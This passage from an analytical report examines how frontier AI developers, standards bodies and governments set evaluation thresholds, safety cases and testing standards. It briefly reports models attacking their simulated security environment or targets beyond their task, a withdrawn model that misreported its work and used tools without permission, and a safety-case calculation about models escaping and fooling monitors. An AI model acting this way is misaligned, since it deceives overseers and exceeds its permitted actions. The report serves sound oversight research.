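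The right tier can also depend on the result. If a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, the Forum would let the developer publish little more than the overall risk level. Some of the experts it consulted want more openness when a developer claims a model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense, because outsiders have more reason to doubt a reassuring claim from a company that wants to release its model. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of the companies' safety claims, argued that their reports on biological abilities did not support such claims.

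Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI later said that their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities, according to Stein-Perlman. Their case for safety then depended on safeguards. The most informative evidence about a safeguard is often a description of how somebody broke it, which belongs in the most private tier. The Forum proposes delaying publication until the developer has fixed the weakness or a set time has passed, for example 12 months. A delay works well for a fault in one filter, but less well for a method that still defeats the next model.

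Developers can also publish a redacted report or put the sensitive material in a confidential annex for selected readers. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 links to a redacted version of its August Risk Report. Under STREAM, a developer loses no marks for withholding hazardous details if it gives them to an independent organisation, such as a government testing institute, and includes that organisation's statement in the card.

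Such a statement is useful only if it is specific. An institute that only confirms it received an annex tells the public almost nothing about the test. A standard should require the institute to say what it read, how long it had, whether it repeated any of the work and whether it agrees with the developer's conclusion. The institute should also say whether the developer could edit or block the statement, as METR did in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

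## How can test results decide whether a model is trained or released?

Safety frameworks connect tests to decisions through if-then rules. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before training it further or releasing it. Such a rule needs a threshold, a test that shows whether the model has reached it, a required safeguard, and someone with the authority to decide.

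In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) want measurable thresholds for both the capability that triggers a safeguard and the strength of that safeguard. In a made-up example, if a model solves 60% of a private set of hacking tasks, its filters must withstand 200 hours of attack by experts. If the filters fail, the developer should pause development or release until they pass. METR found conditions for halting in the published policies it compared.

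Anthropic applied such a rule in May 2025. Its evaluators found that Claude Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons, so the company released the model with stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

### Three frameworks for one risk

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, but they divide the risk differently. The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and its version history, OpenAI's documents, the safety report for Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong.

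| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | Chemical and biological weapons | Biological and chemical capabilities | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together |
| Thresholds | Include a separate one for producing novel weapons | "High", then "Critical" | Critical capability levels (CCLs), and a second set called TCLs |
| Response | Mitigations, with Anthropic's own plans kept apart from its advice for the whole industry | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A response plan once the model reaches an alert threshold |
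| Who decides | Senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some directors | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | Internal safety councils, which review and approve the plan |

If OpenAI announced that one model had reached "High" for biology, and Anthropic announced that another was below its threshold for novel weapons, readers could not tell which model was more dangerous. Anthropic's threshold depends partly on whether the weapon is new. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could help with a known weapon that kills thousands but be no use for a new one.

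The thresholds also change. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May to more closely match the threat it had in mind. Two Anthropic models could therefore get different verdicts because the company tested one in April and the other in June.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI complained that there was no common measure and said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors followed comparable standards. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed common limits based partly on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity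 of 4. Under the proposal, developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

Perplexity would be hard to manipulate by redefining a threat, and every developer can calculate it. But developers would have to use the same hidden text and correct for the different ways their models divide text into tokens. Perplexity also doesn't show whether a model follows instructions or can design a pathogen. Developers could use it to decide when to stop and run more tests, but those tests would need their own thresholds.

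### Leaving room between tests

A model can pass one test and become dangerous before the next. Developers need a warning level far enough below the danger level to cover the growth in between. If an ability doubles every *d* months and tests come every *t* months, then:

- Growth between tests = 2^(*t*/*d*)
- Warning level = danger level / 2^(*t*/*d*)

Suppose an ability doubles every four months and the developer tests every six. The ability can grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests, so the warning level must be about 35% of the danger level. If the developer considers it dangerous for a model to complete hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours, it should act when a model can complete tasks that take about 14 hours. A model that can complete tasks of just under 14 hours at one test would reach about 40 hours by the next.

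| Time between tests | Growth, if the ability doubles every four months | Warning level, as a share of the danger level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 84% |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 59% |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 35% |
| 12 months | 8 times | 13% |

The calculation assumes that growth is steady, that the developer knows the doubling time, that the test measures the ability accurately and that safeguards are ready as soon as the model reaches the warning level. If the safeguards take two months to install, the developer has to allow for eight months of growth, and the warning level falls to 25%. If the test also understates the ability by a fifth because of weak elicitation, the warning level falls to 20%. The ability must also be measured on a scale where doubling makes sense, such as task length. A percentage score on a benchmark doesn't work because a score of 60% cannot double.

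The riskiest assumption is that capabilities grow steadily. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research in which in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power. Developers can reduce the risk of missing such a jump by scheduling tests by computing power as well as by date. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests at least once per doubling of effective training compute, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. The assessment described this as safer than Anthropic's wider interval at the time. Developers still need tests scheduled by date because a better harness can improve a model after training ends.

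### When nobody can rule out the danger

Test results often leave it unclear whether a model has reached a threshold. A framework can require the developer to take precautions only once someone has shown that the model is dangerous, or to take them until someone has shown that it isn't. This choice determines who has to produce the evidence and whether precautions apply in the meantime.

Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm from continuing with a dangerous model, and *C* the cost of delaying a safe one. Delay is better on average when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as:

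*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If the harm would be 50 times as bad as a delay, the developer should delay even when the chance of danger is only about 2%. Requiring 95% certainty of danger before delaying would make sense only if a needless delay were 19 times as bad as the harm. Nobody knows the probability or size of the harm precisely for a frontier model, but for severe harms it is hard to think of plausible numbers that favour requiring proof before delaying.

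OpenAI acted before it had proof in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, it announced that early tests and expert assessments of GPT-6 Astra meant it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities. A model reaches that level in either of two ways:

- It finds and develops working exploits for unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
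- It devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* sets a lower bar for "High". A model meets it if it can develop remote exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully help people with complex, stealthy intrusions.

OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and it began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold. The Hugging Face break-in in July was a major reason for these pauses, so they cannot be attributed to the threshold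 alone.

The monitoring rules put the burden of proof on those who want to continue. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

By 1 September, OpenAI had proof of Astra's hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits from known vulnerabilities. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in some browsers. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a protected browser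 and gained full control of a protected operating system. If the rule had required proof, the strict controls could have started 25 days later than they did.

Although Astra reached "Critical", OpenAI could still release it if it judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and it decided that they did. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

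These results support the claim that Astra was an improvement, but they are weaker evidence that it was safe enough. One in twelve jailbreak requests still got past the model's own refusals, so OpenAI also relied on filters outside the model and restricted access. Astra also behaved worse than earlier OpenAI models in UK AISI's September simulations, attacking targets outside its task more often. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that false alarms from the safeguards might stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

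Tests can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, which weakens any rule based on what developers can't rule out. As models improve, developers may be unable to show that a model falls below any threshold, and the rule would then treat every model alike. Google could not rule out that Argon had reached several thresholds, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Gemini 4 Argon*. Mowshowitz often couldn't tell what the scores in Google's report meant. Google first gave the model to trusted cyber defenders, without its cyber guardrails, and planned to strengthen its safeguards before wider release, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. The rule would be more useful if developers stated in advance which results would show that a model is below a threshold, as STREAM encourages.

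### Arguing that a training run is safe

Once a model reaches a dangerous level, its developer needs an argument that the safeguards are sufficient. Safety-critical industries have long presented such arguments as safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using them for decisions about development as well as release.

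*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) starts with the simplest argument, that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI could not argue this for Astra's hacking skills after 1 September. A developer in that position can argue that its controls would prevent harm even if the model tried to cause it, or that the model is unlikely to try.

A safety case for a training run might combine these arguments by multiplying probabilities. Suppose a model tries to escape in 1% of runs, its environment fails to hold it in 1% of those attempts, and the monitors miss 10% of the escapes. The chance of an unnoticed escape would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000 runs. But this assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If every model skilled enough to escape could also fool the monitors, the chance would be 1 in 10,000. A good safety case would state the assumption and give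 evidence for it, so that critics know what to challenge.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new levels of AI capability bring unexpected behaviour that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

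A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the proposed procedure:

- The safety case covers the model's training, its containment and the monitoring of its behaviour.
- A colleague outside the authoring team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
- Senior leaders then review the case, including a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
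- Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.
- If staff discover a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, they start a prepared plan to pause every affected run.
- Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to verify it.

The dissent report may be the most valuable part, since the people who want to run the training are badly placed to find faults in their own argument. Each reviewer can also veto the run without persuading the others. However, all the named reviewers work for OpenAI, and a veto would stop a run that the company needs for its next product. OpenAI was still putting the procedure into practice in September, but by 18 November it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

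### When the rules became inconvenient

OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, the same week it published the proposal. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways (quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further for future releases.

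Chief executive Sam Altman described the decision as a normal part of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Mowshowitz welcomed the cancellation and the publicity OpenAI gave it, but regretted that it had been necessary and expected the problem to recur. A dishonest assistant is a poor product as well as a hazard, so the case does not show whether OpenAI would hold back a model that customers liked. Jain's comparison with the previous model also leaves open how much deception would be too much, because a model that only has to match the last one can be released with the same faults.

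David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and published a critical essay in October. According to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he blamed the company's culture, saying it rushed from one launch to the next with too little time for care, and thought new rules alone would not be enough. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

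Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, promised not to scale its models to a dangerous level without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic argued that pausing regardless of what its competitors did would not make the world safer, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company credited the old policy with stronger safeguards and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks. But the policy had not produced agreement about how risky models were, especially in biology, and governments had acted slowly. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change at Anthropic, considered the specific commitments a mistake and preferred ambitious goals.

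The new version relies on disclosure and internal review. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of its safety plans and a Risk Report every three to six months, and senior leaders can veto major advances in capability. Anthropic also lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry would need, without promising to adopt all of them on its own. In a second post on the policy, thezvi calls it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

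Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly, but argues that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust future promises. Obsolete had made a similar complaint in May 2025, when it pointed out that Anthropic had released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without first publishing the full definition of ASL-4 it had promised in 2023. Anthropic replied that it had revised that part of the policy in 2024 and that the current version included capability thresholds for ASL-4.

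Anthropic is right that if one company pauses, a less careful one could take the lead. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause.

In November, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next frontier model from that month to January, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that the company wanted better security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. This supports Anthropic's claim that it can be careful without a binding promise, though outsiders could not have predicted the delay or required it.

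### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI measured how much developers commit to in writing. They graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths. Frameworks score between 0 and 100% on each criterion, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

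Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%, Google DeepMind at 20% and a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing score on each criterion would score 54% overall.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Highest score | Score from copying the best answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
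| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

Risk analysis, which includes thresholds, had the fewest good practices to copy. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Almost none had a process for finding new kinds of risk. Governance had the widest gap between typical and best practice, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Several frameworks measured risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards.

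The scores are low partly because the companies are compared with industries that have managed risk for decades. The grades also involve judgement, and SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from before the company dropped its pledge to pause.

A company's practice can also differ from its written framework. xAI promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without a model card. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber skills. The final framework, published the following month, left them out. Other companies may do more than they publish and get a lower grade than they deserve. The grades also don't measure the quality of a commitment, so a company could earn full marks for a clear threshold that is too high to identify a dangerous model before release.

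## How do standards bodies and government institutes write standards, and can they keep pace?

A developer can rewrite its own safety framework whenever it likes, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but to change a formal standard it would have to persuade an international committee. An agency can revise a government guideline without a vote, but the developer cannot revise it. Committees and agencies both need time to write, and the models keep changing while they do.

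### How ISO and IEC make a standard

ISO and IEC develop AI standards through a joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which first met in Beijing in April 2018. Its members are national standards bodies, not companies. Thirty-nine countries can vote, including the United States, China, Rwanda and Luxembourg, and 25 more observe. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs the secretariat. Five working groups draft most of the texts, and a joint group with the software engineering committee works on testing.

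A full standard normally goes through six steps:

1. **Proposal.** A member proposes a project, often with a first draft attached. Two-thirds of the members that vote must approve it, and at least five must promise to supply experts.
2. **Working drafts.** The experts write and revise the text.
3. **Committee draft.** National bodies send comments, and the experts respond to each one. They may repeat this step if the members still disagree.
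4. **Enquiry draft.** Countries vote over 12 weeks. Two-thirds of the committee's voting members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against.
5. **Final draft.** Countries vote again under the same rule. The committee can skip this vote if the enquiry led to no technical changes.
6. **Publication.** Members review the standard within five years and decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw it.

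If all 39 members vote on an enquiry draft and nobody else does, any ten countries can block it, because ten votes against is more than a quarter. The draft therefore needs 30 votes in favour, four more than the two-thirds threshold of 26. The rule protects minorities, but it also gives drafters a reason to remove anything ten countries might dislike, such as a strict pass mark.

ISO offers schedules of 18, 24 or 36 months from project approval to publication, not counting the time spent preparing the proposal.

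The experts who write standards mostly work for technology companies, consultancies, universities and public agencies. ISO is funded by membership fees and sales of standards, while the experts' employers usually pay for their time and travel. A large company can therefore send someone to every meeting, but a small nonprofit may have to choose which ones to attend. Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation have liaison status, so they can join the discussion but not vote. Few people have tested frontier models, and their employers also need them for the next release.

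Four of the resulting documents bear most directly on model testing.

| Document | Status | Subject | What it leaves out for frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Part 2, an overview, came out in 2025; parts on red teaming and generated text were then in preparation | How to apply software-testing standards to AI systems | Thresholds for dangerous abilities |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Published in 2023 | Qualities an AI system should have, such as robustness and user control | Test tasks and pass marks for those qualities |
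| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2023 | How an organisation manages its AI work | Any test of a particular model |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Published in 2022 | How to measure a model that sorts items into classes | Free-form answers and tasks with many steps |

The last of these appeared in the same year as ChatGPT. It is still useful for evaluating a spam filter, because every email is either spam or not, but it doesn't help with grading an agent that spends six hours on a hacking task. Both TS 4213 and Part 2 of the testing series are technical specifications, which ISO uses for subjects that are still developing and which need fewer votes than full standards.

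### Europe's late standards

In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, accuracy and human oversight. A company that follows such a "harmonised" standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the EU's AI Act. Their joint committee writing the standards, JTC 21, missed its April 2025 deadline. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC allowed delayed drafts to skip the final vote if they had passed the enquiry vote. They aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, about 20 months late.

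One cause was that the request came more than a year before the Act was final, so the experts began with a text that was still changing. They also could not simply adopt the ISO/IEC standards, because those define risk mainly in terms of an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Finally, the experts had to reach consensus on several long documents at once.

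In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because JTC 21's standards weren't ready. Even if they had been on time, they would have covered uses such as hiring and credit scoring, not the dangerous abilities of general-purpose models. The EU handles those through its code of practice, which experts wrote in under a year.

### NIST's drafts for committees to finish

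NIST can publish a guideline without an international vote, which saves time when its staff have something to build on. NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices for responding to AI incidents in training and testing in October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the agencies drew on a NIST guide to cybersecurity incidents and on a May workshop. A White House plan had called for such work in July 2025, so the effort took about 15 months.

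Guidance takes longer to write when there is no settled method. For its report on monitoring AI systems after release, NIST (2026) held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed the literature. The report, published in March 2026, catalogues practices, gaps and open questions, and notes repeated calls for further guidance.

NIST's "zero drafts" are meant to combine an agency's speed with a committee's consensus. Participants in NIST's consultations complained that AI standards come too slowly and that too few kinds of people help write them. Fixing both is hard because more participants usually means more disagreement. NIST tries to do so by collecting the disagreements early. It says it first asks which topics matter most, then publishes a concept paper, writes a draft, revises it after further comments, and submits it to a standards body as a proposal. NIST's slides show the text entering the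 formal process at an advanced stage, so a committee could spend less time on working drafts.

The pilot began in March 2025 with two of the four topics that NIST had offered. The first full draft, on public documentation of models and datasets, came out 16 months later. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) gives 16 September as the deadline for comments. The draft on testing was still an outline at the end of July 2026. If NIST submitted the documentation draft in January 2027 and a committee finished it in 18 months, the shortest schedule, the standard would appear in July 2028, more than three years after the project began. The pilot may have widened participation, but there is no evidence yet that it saves time.

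NIST plans to make the testing draft a general framework in which each organisation defines its own requirements and objectives, without going into specific methods. Such a framework would go out of date slowly because it would not depend on any benchmark. But two laboratories could both follow it, choose different evaluation harnesses and get very different scores for the same model.

NIST is also trying to influence standards that companies write. It launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the agency will support industry-led standards for agents and American leadership in international bodies, encourage open-source protocols, and fund or conduct research on agents' security and identity. The main purpose is to let agents work safely with other software.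 For example, a shop's website needs to know which customer an agent represents and what that customer has allowed it to buy. Verifiable identities could also help testers by making agents' logs clearer, but the initiative does not set out how to test whether an agent would escape its environment.

### How CAISI became CAISSI

The American testing centre has changed its name twice. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first change, from the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI, at President Trump's direction, according to NIST (2025). CAISI became industry's main contact in government for testing.

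The second change, to CAISSI, came in October 2026. NIST has not explained it on the centre's web page, but the likely reason is the executive order on "super intelligence" that Trump signed in September. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, federal agencies must use the new term in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents.

The order gives "super intelligence" the same meaning that US law gives to artificial intelligence, so the new name does not limit the centre to more capable systems. It does complicate the vocabulary of standards, because researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine that outperforms people at everything, while ISO and IEC use "artificial intelligence" for systems that exist. NIST has already used the abbreviation "SI" in the title of its November draft on human uplift studies. If it offers such a text to SC 42, someone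 will have to change the terms back to "artificial intelligence". The order also calls for a proposed legal definition, which could differ from the current one.

A change in who runs the centre may matter more. The White House planned to bring three senior CAISSI officials over from the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites a report by The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. An official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. This could get test results to decision-makers sooner, but it would bring the testers closer to people with a political interest in the results.

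NIST says CAISI's tasks include guarding American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation and working with NIST to ensure US dominance of international standards. The United States has one of 39 votes in SC 42, but its experts can still shape a text by bringing the best draft, and the zero drafts can help them do that. Other countries may be slower to accept even a good draft if its sponsor describes the aim as dominance.

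### Tests that several governments run together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science studies whether testers in different countries can get the same result. In its first joint exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers measured the academic knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, its command of several languages, and whether it invented facts when asked about a text it had been given.

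The second exercise tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy, crime and jailbreaks, then compared an AI grader's verdicts with those of human reviewers. The models' safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the AI grader's reliability also varied. An English-only test therefore can't support a claim about a model's safety in other languages, and testers need to check an AI grader separately in each language.

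In July 2025, the network turned to testing agents. Singapore's institute led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led tests on cybersecurity. The participants focused on how to run such tests rather than on ranking the models, which was sensible because small differences in the harness can change the ranking.

The network published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026, according to NIST, and finished its guide for outside testers that July. The guide came 20 months after the first joint exercise and still excludes agents. That pace is similar to a quick ISO project's, even though the network has ten members instead of 39 and holds no formal votes. Much of the time therefore seems to go into learning how to test, and a simpler voting procedure would not shorten that work.

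### China's standards

China does not belong to the network, but it votes in SC 42 and leads one of its working groups. That makes SC 42 one of the few places where Chinese and American experts work on the same text.

China's domestic test standards set more specific numerical requirements than those of most countries. Its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued security requirements for generative AI services in February 2024, and a national standard on the same subject followed in April 2025. Under the 2024 requirements, a provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including banned political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. People then check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

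With 1,000 questions and a score of 90%, the 95% confidence interval is about two percentage points either way, so a much worse service would rarely pass by chance. A more serious problem is that each provider builds its own question bank, so one company's 90% may come from harder questions than another's. The requirements also cover only what a service says to the public and do not measure how much a model could help an expert attacker.

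Other Chinese organisations have begun to work on that. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists a safety benchmark from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a risk management framework for frontier AI that Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI updated in July 2026. These resemble American developers' safety frameworks more than formal standards. Also in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. If the new body starts to coordinate test methods, countries may have to choose between two sets of them.

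### Countries that cannot run the tests

The World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, also assessed how prepared 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Researchers from Renmin University and the Beijing institute led the writing, with a co-lead from the University of Cambridge. They graded each country on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. The table shows how many countries had "relatively stable arrangements" for each of five indicators.

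| Indicator | Countries, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Taking part in international standards work and sharing test protocols | 14 |
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 |
| Red teaming, system evaluation and safety audits | 9 or fewer |
| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | 5 |

Many more countries can write a standard than can run the tests it might require. A government that cannot run the tests can adopt an international standard, but it may still have to rely on a foreign laboratory or the developer for the results. It then needs an agreement on whose certificates to accept, but at most seven of the 24 had stable arrangements for recognising one another's certification, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders.

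The figures are rough, and the conference warns against using the grades as a ranking. A country that keeps its testing secret would look less prepared than it is. Only three of the 24 countries are lower-middle- or low-income, so a different grade for one of them would change that group's share on an indicator by 33 percentage points. The study probably understates the gap because it leaves out most of the world's poorer countries.

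Eswatini's standards authority and a company called AICE Africa launched a centre for AI safety and standards on 27 October 2026, allAfrica reports. They plan a laboratory that would test AI systems against international standards while accounting for African languages, data and infrastructure. Before it can certify anything, the centre needs validated test methods, qualified staff and accreditation. For now it will train its own people and draw on ISO/IEC 42001 and a guide to risk management. Its staff could adapt a published test method to siSwati, so a method would help them more than a score from an American laboratory, which would measure the model's performance in English.

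### A benchmark that lasted 14 months

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The best model solved about 5% of Tier 4 in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of its problems, and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The corrections can explain only a small part of the rise. If 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect model would still have scored 58% on the old version, far above 5%.

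Suppose that SC 42 had approved a project in July 2025 to make Tier 4 the standard test of mathematical ability. On a 36-month schedule, the standard would appear in July 2028, 22 months after Astra's result. On the 18-month schedule, it would appear in January 2027, still four months after the result. During that time, the committee would also have needed to correct almost half the problems, with national bodies commenting on the changes.

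Governments can have the same trouble with their own tests. Scale AI and the US testing centre announced their partnership in February 2025, and their first benchmark, DualChem, came out at least 20 months later. FedScoop reported that the best of about 30 frontier models answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, so the benchmark was still useful when it arrived. But if chemistry scores rose as quickly as those in mathematics, DualChem would stop being useful in less time than it took to produce.

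The complaint that formal standards are too slow is correct for any standard that contains the test questions, but much weaker for standards that cover the rest of a test. The formulas for a score's uncertainty do not depend on which model is tested, and a requirement to publish the test harness will make as much sense in 2030 as it does now.

### A fixed procedure with replaceable questions

An obvious way to keep pace is to standardise the evaluation procedure and let somebody replace the questions. Flu vaccines work this way. The World Health Organization recommends new strains twice a year, and manufacturers update the vaccine without waiting for a new standard on how to make one. NIST already runs its AI Technology Evaluation similarly, with data that *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes as exclusive.

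Replacing the questions changes what a threshold means. If a developer must add safeguards when a model scores 60%, a harder set of questions could let a dangerous model avoid them, and an easier set could require them for a harmless one. Exam boards deal with this every year by comparing the old paper with the new one. AI testers could do the same by running a group of models on both sets. If models that score 60% on the old questions average 45% on the new ones, the new threshold would be 45%.

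This works only while strong models still get different scores on the old test. Astra was one problem short of a perfect score on Tier 4, which shows that it is very good but leaves almost no room to measure how much better the next model is. Testers would have to introduce new questions well before that point, perhaps when the best model reaches 80%. The standard could set that level in advance, so that nobody argues about it after seeing a particular company's score.

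Test procedures also go out of date, though more slowly than test questions. A procedure designed for single questions and answers is of little use for evaluating agents. Compaction raised scores on ARC-AGI-3 so much that a 2024 rule on what a harness may contain would already need revision. Models that recognise a test can make a procedure less reliable even when the questions are new. A standard that fixed every detail of the harness would go out of date, just as one that fixed the questions would.

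Standards would work better if each part went to the body that can update it often enough. ISO and IEC could set the terms, the statistics, the reporting requirements and the rules for replacing questions, and review them every five years. NIST and the International Network could revise the advice on harnesses, elicitation and agents each year. The questions could change whenever changes in the models make it necessary. A formal standard can refer to these outside documents, but if it always points to the latest version, the countries that voted for it have agreed to rules they haven't seen. They might accept this for a list of permitted tools but not for a threshold.

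The group that maintains the test questions would have a lot of power. It could make the test easier, delay a correction that hurts a particular company, or let a developer see the questions early. The Chinese requirements show the risk of leaving the job to each provider. A government institute would be more independent of the developers, but it needs money and specialists, and its priorities can change with the administration. Developers have the specialists and computing power and are the first to see what new models can do, but they would be writing a test that their own models have to pass.

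## Should frontier developers write the standards themselves?

OpenAI has confirmed that it is working with Google and Anthropic on an industry body to set standards for frontier AI. Its working name, according to news reports, is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The three companies know their own models better than any government institute does and could move faster than an ISO committee, but they would be writing rules for their own products.

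### From an essay to a plan

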